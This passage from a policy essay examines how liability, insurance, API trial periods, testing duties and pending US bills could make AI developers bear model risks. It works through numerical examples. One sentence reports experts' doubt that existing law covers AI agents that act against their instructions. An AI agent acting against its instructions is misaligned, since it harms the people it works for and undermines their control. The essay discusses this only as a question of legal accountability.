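Investors might also protect themselves by betting against technology shares, which would probably fall after an AI disaster. This would make the bonds easier to sell, but investors who did it would have less reason to study the developer's safety work. The bond price would still give some information about the risk. AI Frontiers notes that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

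### API access before open weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model through an API for several months. During that time it would see some of the failures and could still withdraw the model. Adelino and colleagues described a similar effect in mortgages, where a lender that waits to sell a loan still bears the risk of an early default.

A trial period is a good way to find rare faults. Few deployers could run enough tests to find a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, but a busy API would probably produce several on the first day. Somebody still has to notice and report them. A trial period also can't show what attackers could do after retraining the model, so it doesn't replace tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

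Waiting also harms users who need a copy they can alter or run privately. Suppose a six-month delay costs them $1.8 million. A hidden fault would cause $2.4 million of harm if the developer published the weights immediately, but only $100,000 if it found the fault during the trial and fixed it before publication. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above about 78%. For a model whose faults could cause $100 million of harm, a chance of about 2% would be enough.

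Developers could game a fixed waiting period by admitting only a few users, or by putting filters on the API that hide faults in the model. They could also publish a different version when the period ends. A useful rule would require a minimum amount of varied use and some testing without filters, and would restart the period after a substantial change to the model. Small developers that can't afford to run a public service could ask a cloud company to host the trial.

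### Small developers and uninsurable losses

A university or nonprofit that gives away a model earns no fees to pay for insurance. Even a small premium might stop it from publishing, although most of the benefit of its work goes to other people. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill exempts accredited universities that are independent of the developers it covers. Its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, also excludes most small developers.

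Such exemptions also have drawbacks. A small firm can make a large model more dangerous with little computing power, and a developer can train a new model just below the threshold. A deposit based on both the model's dangers and the developer's resources would be harder to avoid, but someone would have to test the model first.

Private insurers will not sell enough cover for some disasters. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That law requires operators of American nuclear plants to buy private insurance, makes them share the cost of larger accidents and limits their total liability. CSIS also recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the loss records they need to set prices.

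A government backstop can repeat the original problem if it is free to developers, because taxpayers then carry a risk that the developers control. It weakens incentives less if developers bear a substantial first loss and pay premiums for the public cover based on their risk. A law requiring full private insurance would in effect ban any model that no insurer would fully cover. Lawmakers might want to ban a sufficiently dangerous model, but they should do so openly.

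Making developers keep part of the risk may also slow careful ones while rivals abroad continue at their usual pace. A state can hold a foreign developer liable for harm to its residents, but it may struggle to collect damages. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which people can download from anywhere.

### Direct duties to test

A law can require testing rather than give developers a financial reason to do it. Weil and Arnold favour liability partly because it grows automatically with the risk and lets developers, who often know their systems best, choose the cheapest precautions. Under a law that requires testing, a regulator has to decide in advance which tests matter.

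But liability doesn't correct a developer's mistaken belief that its model is safe. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability alone is an inadequate and in some respects perverse way to govern the most advanced AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. A duty to test and report the results also stops a developer from ignoring a danger for fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit.

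Retention also works badly for a disaster that would ruin everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to release a very powerful AI system. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the first to release would gain $100 billion if all went well, with a 10% chance of a disaster that harmed both rivals equally, whichever of them released the system. Releasing first would be worth $90 billion more on average than letting the rival do so, however bad the disaster, because each rival faces the same chance of the same loss either way.

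A developer in this race already has a large stake in avoiding disaster, but that doesn't restrain it. Liability that fell only on the company that released the system would have to exceed $900 billion to make releasing first unattractive. Tan finds that either large enough private liability or sharing the winner's gains with the loser can stop reckless releases in theory, but acknowledges that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster. A duty that applies before release is much more credible for such dangers.

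Testing duties also have weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depends on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. A developer could also pass a fixed list of tests and ignore a danger that isn't on it. Risk retention can help with this second problem, because the developer still pays for harm the regulator failed to foresee.

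Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later changes to their models, for example by restricting what customers can modify. Many different firms modify models, and few of them increase risk significantly, so duties on all of them would be expensive and hard to enforce. Williams and colleagues would consider such duties where these firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

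### Bills before Congress

Some bills before Congress would increase developers' liability, and at least one would reduce it. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Bill | Effect on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties | Discussion draft |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue them | Draft released in October 2026 |
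| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for defective designs | Introduced in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Protected from some lawsuits in exchange for disclosure | Introduced in 2025 |

The SAFE AI Act combines liability with direct duties. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. States could adopt stronger protections, according to the sponsors in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

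Two rival bills rely more on outside auditors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan also wrote the CLAIM Act, which *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes as an attempt to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents.

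Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want both developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking. According to congress.wiki, the AI LEAD Act would generally require a victim to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. A developer that had tested several designs would know more about such alternatives, but its test records could also help the victim's case.

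The White House said in the autumn that it preferred lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt existing American law covers AI agents that act against their instructions. If the experts are right, relying on lawsuits without changing the law would leave developers with little of this risk.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give developers a safe harbour from lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, provided the developers disclosed information about their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat. In the effort formula, the disclosure would raise v, the share of a developer's care that users can see and pay for, but the safe harbour would lower s, the share of the loss the developer bears.

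With L = 100 and c = 200, a developer that bears half of the loss and whose users see none of its care chooses an effort of 0.25. Suppose the shield cuts its share of the loss to zero, but disclosure lets users see 60% of its care. Effort rises to 0.30 if the professionals who use the tool pay for all the harm, but falls to 0.15 if they can pay for only half and patients are not compensated for the rest. Granting the shield in return for disclosure is therefore safest where professionals are well insured and able to judge the tools they use.

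Other measures would protect developers from more liability. Ball (2025) proposes that developers with private certification should be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. California's SB 813, which offered a similar exchange, failed in 2026. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers even after some disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill requires those reports to explain how the developer assesses and reduces critical risks, and whether it uses outside assessors. A developer could meet that requirement even if its tests were weak, as long as it described them clearly.

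A liability shield also makes the choice of auditor more important. If a certificate saves a developer $10 million a year in expected liability, the developer can afford to pay a lenient auditor generously. Under Connecticut's approach, certification helps a company in court but doesn't settle the case, so developers have more reason to test properly.

None of the five bills in the table is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats.
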